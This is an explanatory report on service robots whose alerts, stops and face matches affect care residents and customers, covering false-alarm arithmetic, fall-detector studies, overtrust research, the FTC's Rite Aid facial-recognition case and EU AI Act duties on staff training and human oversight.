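# Service robots that make decisions about residents and customers: instructing staff, explaining decisions and escalating errors

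## What decisions do service robots make about people?

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial production. It may carry plates to restaurant tables, patrol a care home at night, guide visitors through a hospital or remind someone to take a tablet. It makes decisions about people in the loose sense that what it does affects them, for example when it sends an alert about one resident but not another, or stops in one spot rather than a metre further on. Data protection law gives "automated decision" a narrower meaning, and a person's right to an explanation can depend on whether the robot's action fits that meaning.

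The usual definitions come from *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. "Actuated" means that it has motors or something similar to move it. Autonomy is the robot's ability to do its intended tasks based on its current state and sensing, without a person stepping in. A service robot is a robot in personal or professional use that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". ISO's examples of professional tasks include surveillance, handling items, transporting people and giving guidance or information. ISO puts robots intended as medical electrical equipment in a separate category. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), the draft of the next edition, repeats the definition of a service robot unchanged.

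Much care and security technology falls outside this definition. A camera on a wall or a sensor beside a bed moves nothing, so it is not a robot, however sophisticated its software. A machine that a person steers from a distance is not a robot either, and ISO calls it a robotic device. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, deliberately counts robotic devices among security robots and robots for care at home in *World Robotics* (2025), because the law or the purpose may limit autonomy in those uses. A product sold as a security robot may therefore have a remote operator who decides whom it follows.

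### How many are in use

The International Federation of Robotics reports in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold worldwide in 2025, 24% more than the year before. Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, which includes warehouse robots as well as delivery robots in hotels, hospitals and restaurants. The Federation drew these figures from a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale them up to the whole industry. The figures also cover only sales, so they do not show how many robots work among residents or customers.

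England has a fuller source on care, though it covers sensors rather than robots. In February and March 2025 the government asked managers of registered care services which technologies they used, and 1,085 services replied. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026), 43% used monitoring equipment with sensors, such as falls-prevention or acoustic devices. Another 27% used no care technology, rising to 40% among services supporting ten people or fewer. The Department's list of technologies included smart speakers and virtual reality but not robots, so the 43% does not measure how many services used robots. The survey was voluntary, more than half of the respondents ran home-care services, and the Department advises against using the findings to plan for the whole sector. The survey is also directly relevant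 to instructing staff, because 52% named training costs and high staff turnover as a barrier to adopting care technology.

Ferrer and Waldersee (2026), in *Dancing robots bring support, company to Barcelona elderly*, reported for Reuters that Barcelona had deployed 600 robots, each 1.35 metres tall, with a grant of 3.8 million euros from the EU's recovery funds. The robots are for people in the early stages of cognitive decline. They remind users about medication and appointments, and users can call a social worker through them. The plan reported in Catalan News' *Barcelona to purchase 600 social robots to boost home care services* (2025) was to place 400 in private homes and 200 in care centres.

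"Deployed" may also be too strong. Ara's *When they told me if I wanted to live with a robot* (2026) mentioned some 500 people with a robot at home in August 2026, but Noticia's *В 250 барселонских квартирах уже поселились роботы-компаньоны* (2026), on a Russian-language news site, gave a figure of 250 homes in November, with installation still going on. It seems safe to say that the city bought 600 robots, but it is unclear how many are switched on and in use.

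### From the sensor to the person

People tend to conflate four steps when they talk about what a robot "did". The robot senses when a camera, microphone, radar or bumper produces a signal. It infers when software turns that signal into a claim about the world, such as "somebody is lying on the floor". It acts when it sends a message, speaks, moves or stops. The fourth step is what staff do next, which is often the only step the resident or customer notices.

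A University of New Hampshire laboratory is testing a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in the Durham, New Hampshire, home of Brian Marquis and his wife Brenda. Brian has a brain injury and dementia. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* that the robot uses its own cameras and sensors, along with others in the home, to work out where it is and who is in the room. It reminds Brian to wash only after he has gone into the bathroom.

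The reminder can fail at different steps. If a sensor doesn't register Brian, no reminder comes. If the software mistakes Brenda for Brian, the reminder goes to the wrong person even though every sensor worked. If Brian has already washed, the robot may have sensed and inferred correctly but still give a useless reminder, because the fault is in the rule. A different person has to fix each of these faults. The rule is also the part that people chose, since the robot follows a care protocol on the couple's wall that covers Brian's exercises, meals, medicines and washing. "The robot decided" would poorly explain why Brian heard a reminder at that moment. The article describes one household that is happy with its robot and gives no error rates, so it illustrates the steps but doesn't show how reliably the robot carries them out.

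### Outputs by their effect on a person

A robot output is anything the robot produces that people may act on. The simplest kind is an alert, which reports an event and calls someone to come. The best figures on alerts in care homes come from wall sensors. *الذكاء الاصطناعي يعزز الطمأنينة ويقلص المخاطر في دور الرعاية*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad based on a BBC story, describes a trial in six care homes in Dorset, England, where sensors facing the beds picked up sound and movement at night and sent alerts to care workers' phones. By the local council's own figures, which cover only five of the six homes, total falls dropped by 49.2% and ambulance call-outs by 63.7%. The sensors could detect a resident trying to get out of bed, so alerts may have prevented falls when a care worker arrived in time. These results may not apply to a robot that patrols a corridor, because it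 sees far less of each room than a sensor that watches one bed all night.

A robot can raise a false alarm by reporting something that did not happen, or it can miss an event it should have reported. How much trust a single alert deserves depends on how often each error occurs and how rare falls are.

Unlike an alert, a report does not require anyone to come, and its effect is slower. For example, a patrol log might record that every resident was in bed at two in the morning, but that record may not be used until weeks later, when a family asks what happened that night.

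Prompts suggest that a person do something, and it matters who receives them. Brian hears his own reminder and can ignore it. When a member of staff receives a prompt about someone else, that other person may never learn of it.

A robot's refusal is also an output, even when it looks like a quirk. Dolors Gómez, a 76-year-old in Barcelona, told the newspaper Ara that when she and her robot fail to understand each other, it turns round and says it is going to its charging base. She finds this funny, but the same behaviour could stop someone from reaching a social worker through the robot when they need one.

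A service robot's decisions about movement include when to stop. The International Federation of Robotics has a separate class for indoor delivery robots that work among the public, in restaurants for example, because visitors have no training in how to behave around them. These robots have to cope with unsafe behaviour by people nearby, usually by slowing down or stopping. Stopping is the designed safe response, but it also leaves the robot in people's way.

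When people rely on a monitoring system to alert them, the absence of an alert is also an output, and it is the hardest one to notice. A council official in Dorset said that the sensors had reduced the need for routine night rounds. Residents slept better, but on those nights staff relied on a quiet phone instead of looking in. The phone may be quiet because all is well, because the software missed a fall, or because the signal did not get through. Of the residential services that answered the Department of Health and Social Care, 14% said that they lacked the equipment to connect devices everywhere in their homes. Sometimes the reason is commercial. Infor.pl's *AI aniołem stróżem seniora*, a Polish consumer article, describes a radar fall detector that notifies carers, family and a response centre only if the customer pays for a monitoring subscription.

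People can easily misunderstand what a robot's silence means, as a case in Barcelona shows. In February 2026 a city councillor told the Reuters reporters Ferrer and Waldersee that "in the future" the city wanted the robots to detect risks and alert professionals, for example after a fall. Six months later, the newspaper Ara wrote that the robots were already programmed to raise the alarm in emergencies such as falls. The city may have added the function in between, or Ara may have mistaken a plan for an existing feature. The councillor's account is more first-hand. One user told Reuters that there were lots of people behind the robot, checking whether she had fallen. She is partly right, because she can call a social worker, who can then look through the camera. But if she wrongly believes that help will come without a call, she might take the robot's silence after a fall to mean that help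 is on its way, and not call anyone.

### Who is who

The provider is the company that develops the robot or its AI system and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the robot in its service, such as a care home or a restaurant. In English social care, "provider" normally means the company that runs the care home, which this report calls the deployer. It is not always obvious who the provider is. The American firm Misty Robotics builds the Barcelona robots and the Catalan firm Grup Saltó distributes them in Europe, so a care centre with a faulty robot would first have to find out which of the two is responsible for the fault.

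The deployer's service manager runs the service and is responsible for how staff use the robot. Frontline staff are the care workers, waiters and shop assistants who work beside the robot and meet the affected person. The affected person is the resident, customer, patient or visitor whose treatment depends on the robot's output. When something seems wrong, staff can override the robot by stopping it or setting its output aside. They can also escalate the suspected error by passing it to someone with more authority or knowledge, through an agreed route and within an agreed time.

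ISO's vocabulary also defines the operator as the person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot. On a night shift, that is presumably the nearest care worker, even if nobody has designated her. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, reserves the label "professional" for robots that need a trained operator. It classes many care robots as consumer products, including some that work in care centres, because laypeople can use them, and it counts professional caregivers without specific training on robots as laypeople. The consumer label doesn't prove that staff need no instruction, because a care worker who can work a robot safely may still not know how to interpret its alert about a resident.

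### Three constructed examples

The following three cases are invented and not based on any real home, restaurant or shop. This report tests each rule and finding against them.

A patrol robot rolls along the corridors of a care home at night. When its software detects a possible fall, the robot sends an alert to the phones of the care workers on duty.

A delivery robot carrying plates through a restaurant detects an obstacle, stops in the aisle and waits. A customer in a wheelchair cannot get past it.

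A robot at a shop entrance greets customers and turns its camera towards them. Software compares their faces with photographs of people the shop has banned. When it finds a match, a message on a shop assistant's handset prompts the assistant to ask the customer to leave.

| | (a) Patrol robot | (b) Delivery robot | (c) Entrance robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | A shape low on the floor | Something close ahead | An image of a face |
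| Infers | A resident has fallen | The path is blocked | The face belongs to a banned person |
| Does | Sends an alert | Stops and waits | Sends a prompt to staff |
| Staff then | Go to the room, or dismiss the alert | Move the robot, or fail to notice it | Ask the customer to leave, or check first |
| Affected person | The resident | The wheelchair user | The customer |

The patrol robot and the delivery robot cause harm in different ways. A false alarm from the patrol robot sends a care worker on an unnecessary trip and may wake a resident, but the more serious error is failing to alert staff when something is wrong. The delivery robot can cause harm without making an error. It stopped as designed because something was in its path, but the wheelchair user cannot get round it as customers on foot can. No member of staff took part in that decision, and nobody will reverse it until one of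 them notices.

The entrance robot's match does nothing to the customer until the assistant speaks. To the customer, the assistant has thrown them out, perhaps without mentioning a camera. Other people decided long before whose photographs went on the list and how alike two faces must be for the software to report a match. The assistant made neither choice and may not know about them, but can see the customer and may have served them every week for years. Asking such a customer to leave because the handset shows a match would be overreliance, which means following a robot's output when the available evidence shows that it is wrong.

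## What do staff need to know before they act on a robot's output?

A care worker whose phone reports a possible fall needs to know what else could have set off the alert and how often that happens. A shop assistant whose handset shows a face match needs to know the same about the match before approaching the customer. A service manager can put most of this on one page for staff to read before their first shift with the robot and consult while working.

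Care workers have asked for much the same. *A qualitative exploration of care home workers’ views and training needs* reports interviews with 23 workers in four private UK care homes. The interviews took place in 2019 and early 2020, after residents there had taken part in a trial of Pepper, a humanoid robot that holds conversations. The workers wanted to know what the robot could and could not do, how to operate it and how to handle a malfunction, and they wanted to be able to step in if something went wrong. One worker asked for hands-on practice followed by a group discussion, rather than reading or a video about the robot. A page can't replace that practice, or whatever training the law requires. The interviewees had seen Pepper only briefly and were talking about a hypothetical future, so their answers show what workers expect to need, which may differ from what they would need when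 working with a robot.

### What the page contains

The page has seven entries. The table fills them in for the three constructed examples, so the details are invented too.

| Entry | Patrol robot | Delivery robot | Entrance robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it senses | Shapes low on the floor, seen from the corridor | Objects close ahead | Faces turned towards the camera |
| Where and when it works | Rooms with open doors, 10 pm to 6 am, except while charging | Main aisle, opening hours | Front entrance only |
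| What each output means | "Possible fall": a shape on the floor looks like a person | Standing still: something is in the way | "Match": two pictures look alike |
| What silence does not mean | That the resident is safe, or that the robot has checked the room | That everyone can get past | That nobody on the list is in the shop |
| Known errors | Bedding on the floor sets off alerts; the bed can hide a fall | Stops for bags and chair legs | Poor photographs, hats, bad light |
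| Checks staff make themselves | Go to the room at every alert; keep the usual rounds | Look along the aisle whenever the robot stops | Compare both pictures and confirm who the customer is before approaching about a ban |
| Who may override it | Any care worker on shift | Any waiter | Any assistant may set a match aside |

An alert such as "Resident in room 12 has fallen" overstates what the robot detected. The page should explain that the software found a low shape on the floor of room 12 and classified it as a person.

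The provider can list some of the robot's known errors, but the manager will have to collect others on site, because a mirror or a low armchair in one room may cause half the false alarms. Someone on every shift also needs permission to override the robot's output, including at night, when the manager has gone home.

### How many alerts are real?

A robot that raises a false alarm on 2% of its checks can be wrong in more than 2% of its alerts. Staff who hear the 2% figure may wrongly conclude that 98% of the alerts are genuine. A calculation with illustrative numbers shows the difference.

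Suppose the patrol robot makes 2,000 room checks, and in 10 of them a resident has fallen. The software detects 90% of falls, so it sends 9 true alerts and misses 1 fall. On the other 1,990 checks nobody has fallen, but the software raises a false alarm on 2% of them, or about 40.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident has fallen | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Resident has not fallen | about 40 | about 1,950 | 1,990 |
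| Total | about 49 | about 1,951 | 2,000 |

Staff get about 49 alerts, of which 9, or about 18%, are real. Only 2% of the checks on which nobody has fallen produce a false alert, but there are 199 of these checks for every fall, so false alerts outnumber falls.

Catching more falls would barely change the share of alerts that are real. If the software caught all ten falls, the share would be 20%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would raise it to about 31%.

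The rarity of falls matters even more, and ten falls in 2,000 checks is probably too many. In a systematic review, *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, Lee, Lee and Lee (2025) cite a rate of three to five falls per 1,000 bed-days among hospital patients. If a robot checks each of a care home's 20 rooms ten times a night, 2,000 checks take ten nights, or 200 bed-nights. Even at five falls per 1,000 bed-days, that gives one fall, and only about 2% of the same software's alerts would be real. This is a rough estimate, because care homes differ from hospitals and people don't fall equally often by day and by night, but it suggests that the 18% figure is too high.

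Staff must still answer every alert. In the original example, the chance that a resident has fallen is 1 in 200 on any check, but nearly 1 in 5 after an alert. That is a very good reason to go and look, but staff should do so before writing "fall" in the resident's record. Over the ten nights, staff who answer every alert make about four wasted trips a night, but ignoring the alerts because most are false would leave nine fallen residents on the floor.

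Staff also need to keep doing their own rounds, because one of the ten falls is in the "no alert" column. After a check without an alert, the chance that the resident has fallen is only about 1 in 1,950, which is reassuring about any one room. But no alert will bring anyone to the resident whose fall was missed. The robot's next pass may not help either, because a bed that hid the resident at two o'clock will probably still hide them at three. The resident may then lie there until a care worker next looks in.

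### What researchers have measured

Field tests of fall detectors have produced results as bad as these invented ones, and sometimes much worse. *Evaluation of an Automated Falls Detection Device in Nursing Home Residents* (Lipsitz, Tchalla and colleagues, 2016) compared the alerts from a pendant with the falls that nursing staff recorded. The device registered 128 falls, but only 17 matched a staff record within eight hours. The other 111, or 87%, were false alarms. The medical news service HealthDay reported that staff had recorded 89 falls, of which the device detected 17, or 19%.

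Of the device's alerts, 13% were real, which is not far below the 18% in the worked example. But the device missed four in five falls, far more than the one in ten that the example assumed. The comparison counts only falls that staff wrote down, so some of the 111 false alarms may have been real falls after which the resident got up unseen. Unrecorded falls can't explain why the device missed 72 of the recorded ones. Novartis, a drug company, supported the study because it planned to use the device in a clinical trial, so it had little reason to want such a poor result.

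Another sensor did better. In *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor*, 16 older people wore a motion sensor in daily life for a total of 15,500 hours. It detected 12 of their 15 falls (80%) and raised 0.049 false alarms per hour, or about one every 20 hours. Over the whole study, that comes to roughly 760 false alarms and 12 detected falls, so fewer than 2% of the alerts would have been real. The false alarm rate sounds tolerable for one person, but if 30 residents wore the sensor through a ten-hour night, staff would get about 15 false alarms.

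*Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* reports almost the same rate in a long-term care home. In 214 hours of recordings from nine residents, the software detected the only fall and raised ten false alarms. It had raised none in nearly 29 hours with five young adults, so a provider's test on young volunteers is a poor guide to how the software will perform in a care home. Two of the nine residents set off most of the false alarms, and three set off none. A manager who logs where false alarms come from may find that a few rooms or people account for most of them, and can put those on the page.

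A fall detector advertised with a high accuracy percentage can still raise many false alarms. In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, a method with a specificity of 95.5%, meaning that it correctly classed 95.5% of ordinary movement as "no fall", still raised more than five false alarms an hour. This is because the software judges the same person repeatedly, here presumably more than a hundred times an hour, and each judgement could be wrong. A manager should therefore ask the provider how many false alarms to expect per night and how many falls the system missed in real care homes, since a claim of "95% accurate" gives neither number.

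*Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* tested published detection methods on recordings of actual falls. The methods did considerably worse than in laboratory tests, detecting 57% of falls on average. For several of them, between 17% and 24% of alerts were for real falls. This is close to the figure in the worked example, but it depends on how many ordinary movements the researchers included alongside the falls, so it doesn't predict what share of alerts would be real in a care home.

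Detecting falls does not necessarily prevent injuries either. Lee and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of detection systems in hospitals and long-term care and found no consistent reduction in falls or injurious falls. In one trial the rate of injurious falls was 44% lower with the system, and in another it was 60% higher, but chance could explain either result. Four of the five randomised trials in the review had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. The Dorset council's own figures are more favourable, with falls dropping by almost half.

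All these measurements come from worn or installed sensors and, like the Dorset figures, may not apply to a patrol robot. The manager will have to count alerts, false alarms and missed falls in the home itself, and write the current numbers on the page.

### What false alarms do to staff

Telling staff to answer every alert can lead to alarm fatigue. *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities* (Nahid, Ahad and Inoue, 2025) describes how care workers who get large numbers of false or irrelevant alerts grow desensitised, respond late, or ignore alerts altogether, including the real ones. A resident who falls may then be left waiting on the floor even though the software detected the fall.

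False alarms are a bigger problem at night, when fewer staff are on duty. Stegner and Mutlu (2022), in *Designing for Caregiving*, observed caregivers at a senior living facility in the American Midwest, where one person was on call at night for 85 independent-living apartments. If that person received 15 false alarms, they would have little time for anything else, and a resident might fall while they were answering one.

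One remedy is to send fewer alerts. Nahid and his colleagues built a system that monitors residents through cameras. It applies a set of rules, then uses a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to determine which alerts matter and which nurse should get them. In a seven-day trial with 28 residents and four nurses in three rooms, the system cut the average load to 27.5% of what it is when every alert goes to every nurse.

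Staff who work with a system that filters alerts need its rules written in plain words, or they will take "no alert" to mean that nothing happened. Under the rules that Nahid and colleagues describe, the system can suppress an alert because the resident is moving slowly, because the care plan rates the resident as low-risk, or because the nurse is too far away to arrive in time. In each case, the nurse's phone looks the same as it would if nothing had happened.

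It is also hard to tell how many real events the filter would hide. In the reported results, the system missed 2.3% of the cases it should have flagged, and sending every alert to every nurse missed 79%. Alerting every nurse is unlikely to miss that many real events, so these figures presumably measure whether an alert reached the right nurse rather than how many falls would go without an alert.

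A manager can reduce the burden of alerts on staff by removing the causes of false alarms, such as a robot parked where it films a curtain, and by naming one person per shift to answer every alert so that the others can carry on working. This is safer than leaving tired staff to guess which alerts they can skip.

### Following a robot that is wrong

People can also trust a robot too much. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot guided 26 people through a building before the researchers staged an emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot during the emergency, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

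The experiment is ten years old and does not show how often care workers would rely too much on a robot. Its participants had known the robot for only minutes and were hurried by smoke, whereas a care worker knows the building and the residents and has many nights to learn how the robot behaves. But the result gives reason to doubt that staff will become cautious on their own after seeing the robot make a mistake, so the manager has to tell them what the mistake meant.

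Attaching an explanation to each alert may or may not help staff to spot errors, as experiments with AI advice on a screen give mixed results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check.

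This probably carries over to alerts, although nobody in these studies was caring for a resident. "Fall detected, confidence 93%" may sound convincing but gives a care worker nothing to check, whereas "Shape on the floor to the left of the bed" gives them somewhere to look. With either alert, staff have to check something other than the robot's own output, because looking at its picture again can't reveal a person outside the frame.

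In *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance on assistive robots for social care, Menon argues that making a robot less irritating is also a safety measure. Designers want these robots to help people do things for themselves, so the robot announces that the oven is on and leaves the person to switch it off. If the person ignores the robot, the warning achieves nothing. Menon uses "social credibility" to mean how well a robot follows the social norms around it, such as how often and how urgently it interrupts, how close it comes and whether it responds when someone waves it away. If a robot loses credibility for any reason, people may ignore its prompts or switch it off, and so miss its safety warnings.

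Menon cites an experiment that she says demonstrates this link, and she draws parallels with other machines. For example, drivers who agreed that a speed warning would be useful still wanted to be able to turn it off when it annoyed them. The danger is greatest when a warning contradicts what the person believes, such as that they didn't leave the oven on.

Menon proposes making the robot less intrusive when its credibility falls below a set threshold. It can skip or delay alerts that are not critical to safety, approach people more slowly, and lower its volume. For example, it could skip a routine offer of food or drink. Menon accepts that the robot will do a little less so that people listen to it when it matters.

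That example may not apply in a care home, where offering a drink may be one of the more important things the robot does for a resident who forgets to drink. The service manager, who knows the residents, should decide which prompts the robot may drop, and the page should list them so that staff can give them instead. Menon's advice is also in some tension with the evacuation experiment. Menon notes that people are less willing to switch off a robot they regard as an intelligent, social being, but the same regard might make them follow it when it is wrong. The page therefore has to tell staff and residents how far to believe the robot, because its good manners should only make them pay attention to it.

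### Rite Aid: what happens without a briefing

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The system used fixed cameras and staff phones, not robots, but the alerts and the choices facing staff were almost the same as in the constructed example of the entrance robot.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Rite Aid in federal court. The following allegations come from the FTC's complaint (2023), and Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied them when it settled.

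Cameras in Rite Aid stores captured the faces of people who came in, and software compared them with a database of "persons of interest". Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the database grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Many of its pictures were blurred, badly lit or taken from security footage. The software gave each comparison a confidence score and sent a match alert to employees' phones if the score was above a threshold. The alert generally showed the stored picture, the new picture and an instruction, but not the score, so staff could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

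Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify". If staff believed the match was accurate, they were to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Rite Aid left the final judgement to its employees but gave them very little to base it on.

The software raised thousands of false alarms. From December 2019 to July 2020, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the database. In one five-day period, a single entry produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country, too many for one person to have visited in that time. Employees asked customers to leave because of some of these alerts.

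According to the FTC, employees acting on false matches followed customers around the store, searched them, ordered them out before they could buy medicines, accused them in front of their children or colleagues, and called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the child was so distraught. The software also matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake. Alerts generally showed both pictures on the employee's phone, so if this one did, employees could have seen the mismatch before they acted.

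The harm fell unevenly across racial groups. About 80% of Rite Aid stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they weren't the largest group. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were more likely to have low confidence scores, and alerts with low scores were more likely to be false.

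Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training for employees who used its facial recognition system, but in nearly all cases the company never verified that they had received it. The training materials mostly covered how to navigate the app and add new people to the database, and mentioned false matches briefly or not at all. Nobody taught employees how to judge whether a picture was good enough to compare, how to compare two faces, or how bias can affect such comparisons. Some employees used the system without authorisation or training.

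The second of Rite Aid's two suppliers added a notice to its alerts that the match was "PROBABLE" and that "Discretion is advised," but didn't explain how employees should check it. Rite Aid meant them to call out the name in the database before asking anyone to leave, but by July 2020 most entries had no name. Employees recorded thousands of cases in which they had asked a customer to leave because of a nameless entry. Even when their instructions were to observe the person or provide customer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

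Rite Aid had no error rate to put on a briefing page. It did not measure false matches in its pilot. Employees could later mark an alert as a "Bad Match", but they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. One database entry from a store in the Bronx produced more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, nearly all of them around Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, marking each of those as a bad match, but the picture stayed in the database.

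The case also shows why "answer every alert" can't be the rule for every kind of robot. When a patrol robot reports a fall, staff both check the alert and respond to it by going to the room. With a face match, approaching the customer and asking them to leave harms them if the match is wrong. Staff therefore have to check the match before they approach, and if they can't complete the check, they should serve the customer.

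A judge entered the settlement on 26 February 2024, and the Commission issued its new order on 5 March, as the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* records. The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops or on its online retail platforms for five years and told it to delete the pictures and any software built from them. It also set conditions for any other system that used customers' bodies or voices for security. Before using one, Rite Aid would have to test it under realistic conditions, and it would have to train every operator at least once a year. The training had to cover:

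- how to judge whether an output is wrong
- how to tell whether a picture or recording is good enough to use
- how automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's answer, and confirmation bias can distort that judgement
- the known limits of the system, such as poor image quality or old photographs

For each output, the company would have to record whether it was wrong and what staff did about it. At least once a month, it would have to find and remove pictures that had caused two or more wrong outputs. It would also have to notify customers it acted against and investigate their complaints. Only Rite Aid is bound by the order, but the order's training list covers much of what a shop would need on the page for an entrance robot.

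Rite Aid said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations, Alder reported in The HIPAA Journal. The company described the technology as a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began. The two sides settled, so no court tested the allegations at trial. Bacon (2025) reported in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business* that the chain's last 89 stores closed in the autumn of 2025, after its second bankruptcy. It is therefore no longer possible to observe whether a yearly course would have changed what Rite Aid's employees did with an alert.

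## What must managers teach staff, by law and by standard?

The FTC's order specified what one American company had to teach its staff. The European Union's AI Act covers every organisation that uses AI in its work, but it requires much less. Since July 2026 it has required them to help their staff learn about the AI they use, but it sets no particular level that staff must reach. Stricter rules on oversight by trained people begin in December 2027 and August 2028, and will probably apply to few service robots. The Act does not bind a care home in England, where the regulator applies general care regulations instead. An international standard, ISO 31101, deals specifically with services that use robots, but it is voluntary.

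### The duty to support AI literacy

AI literacy means, roughly, the skills and knowledge people need to make informed decisions about AI. Article 4 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that text on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

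The duty applies however risky the AI is, so a care home must take some steps to ensure staff understand a patrol robot's fall alerts, even if no other part of the Act covers those alerts. It also extends beyond employees to others who operate or use the system on the organisation's behalf. The European Commission said in 2025 that these are people broadly within the organisation's remit, such as contractors. An agency care worker covering a single night presumably counts, and is also the person most likely to have missed the training.

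Article 4 requires the measures to take account of what staff already know, where they will use the system and on whom. It doesn't prescribe a course, a number of hours or a certificate. A home for people with dementia therefore has more to teach its staff than a restaurant does, because if the robot fails to report a fall, the resident may be unable to tell anyone about it. The briefing page and some hands-on practice would presumably count as measures. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

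### Trained oversight of high-risk systems

Articles 14 and 26 ask for more, but only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 concerns how the provider designs the system and hands it over. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
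- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The briefing page already covers much of this, but staff need to practice stopping the robot as well as read about it. The provider also has to think about what a "safe state" is, because the delivery robot in the restaurant aisle is in a safe state even while it blocks the wheelchair user.

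The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Training alone would not satisfy this. For example, a care worker who can recognise a false alarm lacks the necessary authority if they have to wait until morning for permission to dismiss it.

The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could present a risk, it must suspend use and report the problem. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. The AI Act also lets member states keep or introduce rules that protect workers better (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus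 on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke).

Laux and Ruschemeier say in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, while Article 26 covers only competence and training in general. Yet the deployer decides how many alerts one person must handle and whether anyone has time to check them. Awareness alone may also achieve little, since even people who had seen the robot fail followed it in the evacuation experiment.

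### Which service robots are high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or the product it is part of. Annex III to the Act lists the high-risk uses, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic practices.

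The entrance robot falls under biometrics. It identifies people from a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces with a database, which the Act defines as remote biometric identification. Articles 14 and 26 will therefore apply to it from 2 December 2027. Article 14 also bars deployers of such systems from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The only exception is for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A shop with one trained assistant on duty could not ask a customer to leave because of a match, even if the two pictures were very good. Whether the shop may scan faces at all depends largely on data protection law.

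Two other features could make a care robot high-risk. Software that infers emotions from a face or voice is also on the biometrics list, so a companion robot meant to detect sadness in residents may qualify. The high-risk list also covers employment. A manager who wants software to rate care workers by how fast they answer the robot's alerts should take advice first, because this use may bring the robot under rules that did not apply when it only detected falls.

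Under the product route in Article 6(1), the AI must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product. A safety component is a part that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

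The delivery robot's collision avoidance seems to meet the first condition, because it is meant to prevent injuries. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a very similar example, a vision system that detects people near an industrial robot and makes it stop or slow down. The second condition depends on how the EU's Machinery Regulation classifies the robot. Under the draft, the condition is met even if the manufacturer is allowed to avoid the outside assessment by applying harmonised standards (European standards that the EU recognises for this purpose). A restaurant manager can't tell the robot's classification by looking at it and should ask the provider.

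A Wi-Fi connection alone should not make the robot high-risk. The July amendments exclude products from the high-risk category if they need outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

### How the Machinery Regulation now fits

Articles 14 and 26 will not apply directly to the delivery robot's collision avoidance, even if it is high-risk. The European Parliament and Council moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I to avoid overlaps between the two laws, and only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. The Commission's draft guidelines predate this change, so they are still useful on what counts as a safety component but out of date on the legal consequences for machinery.

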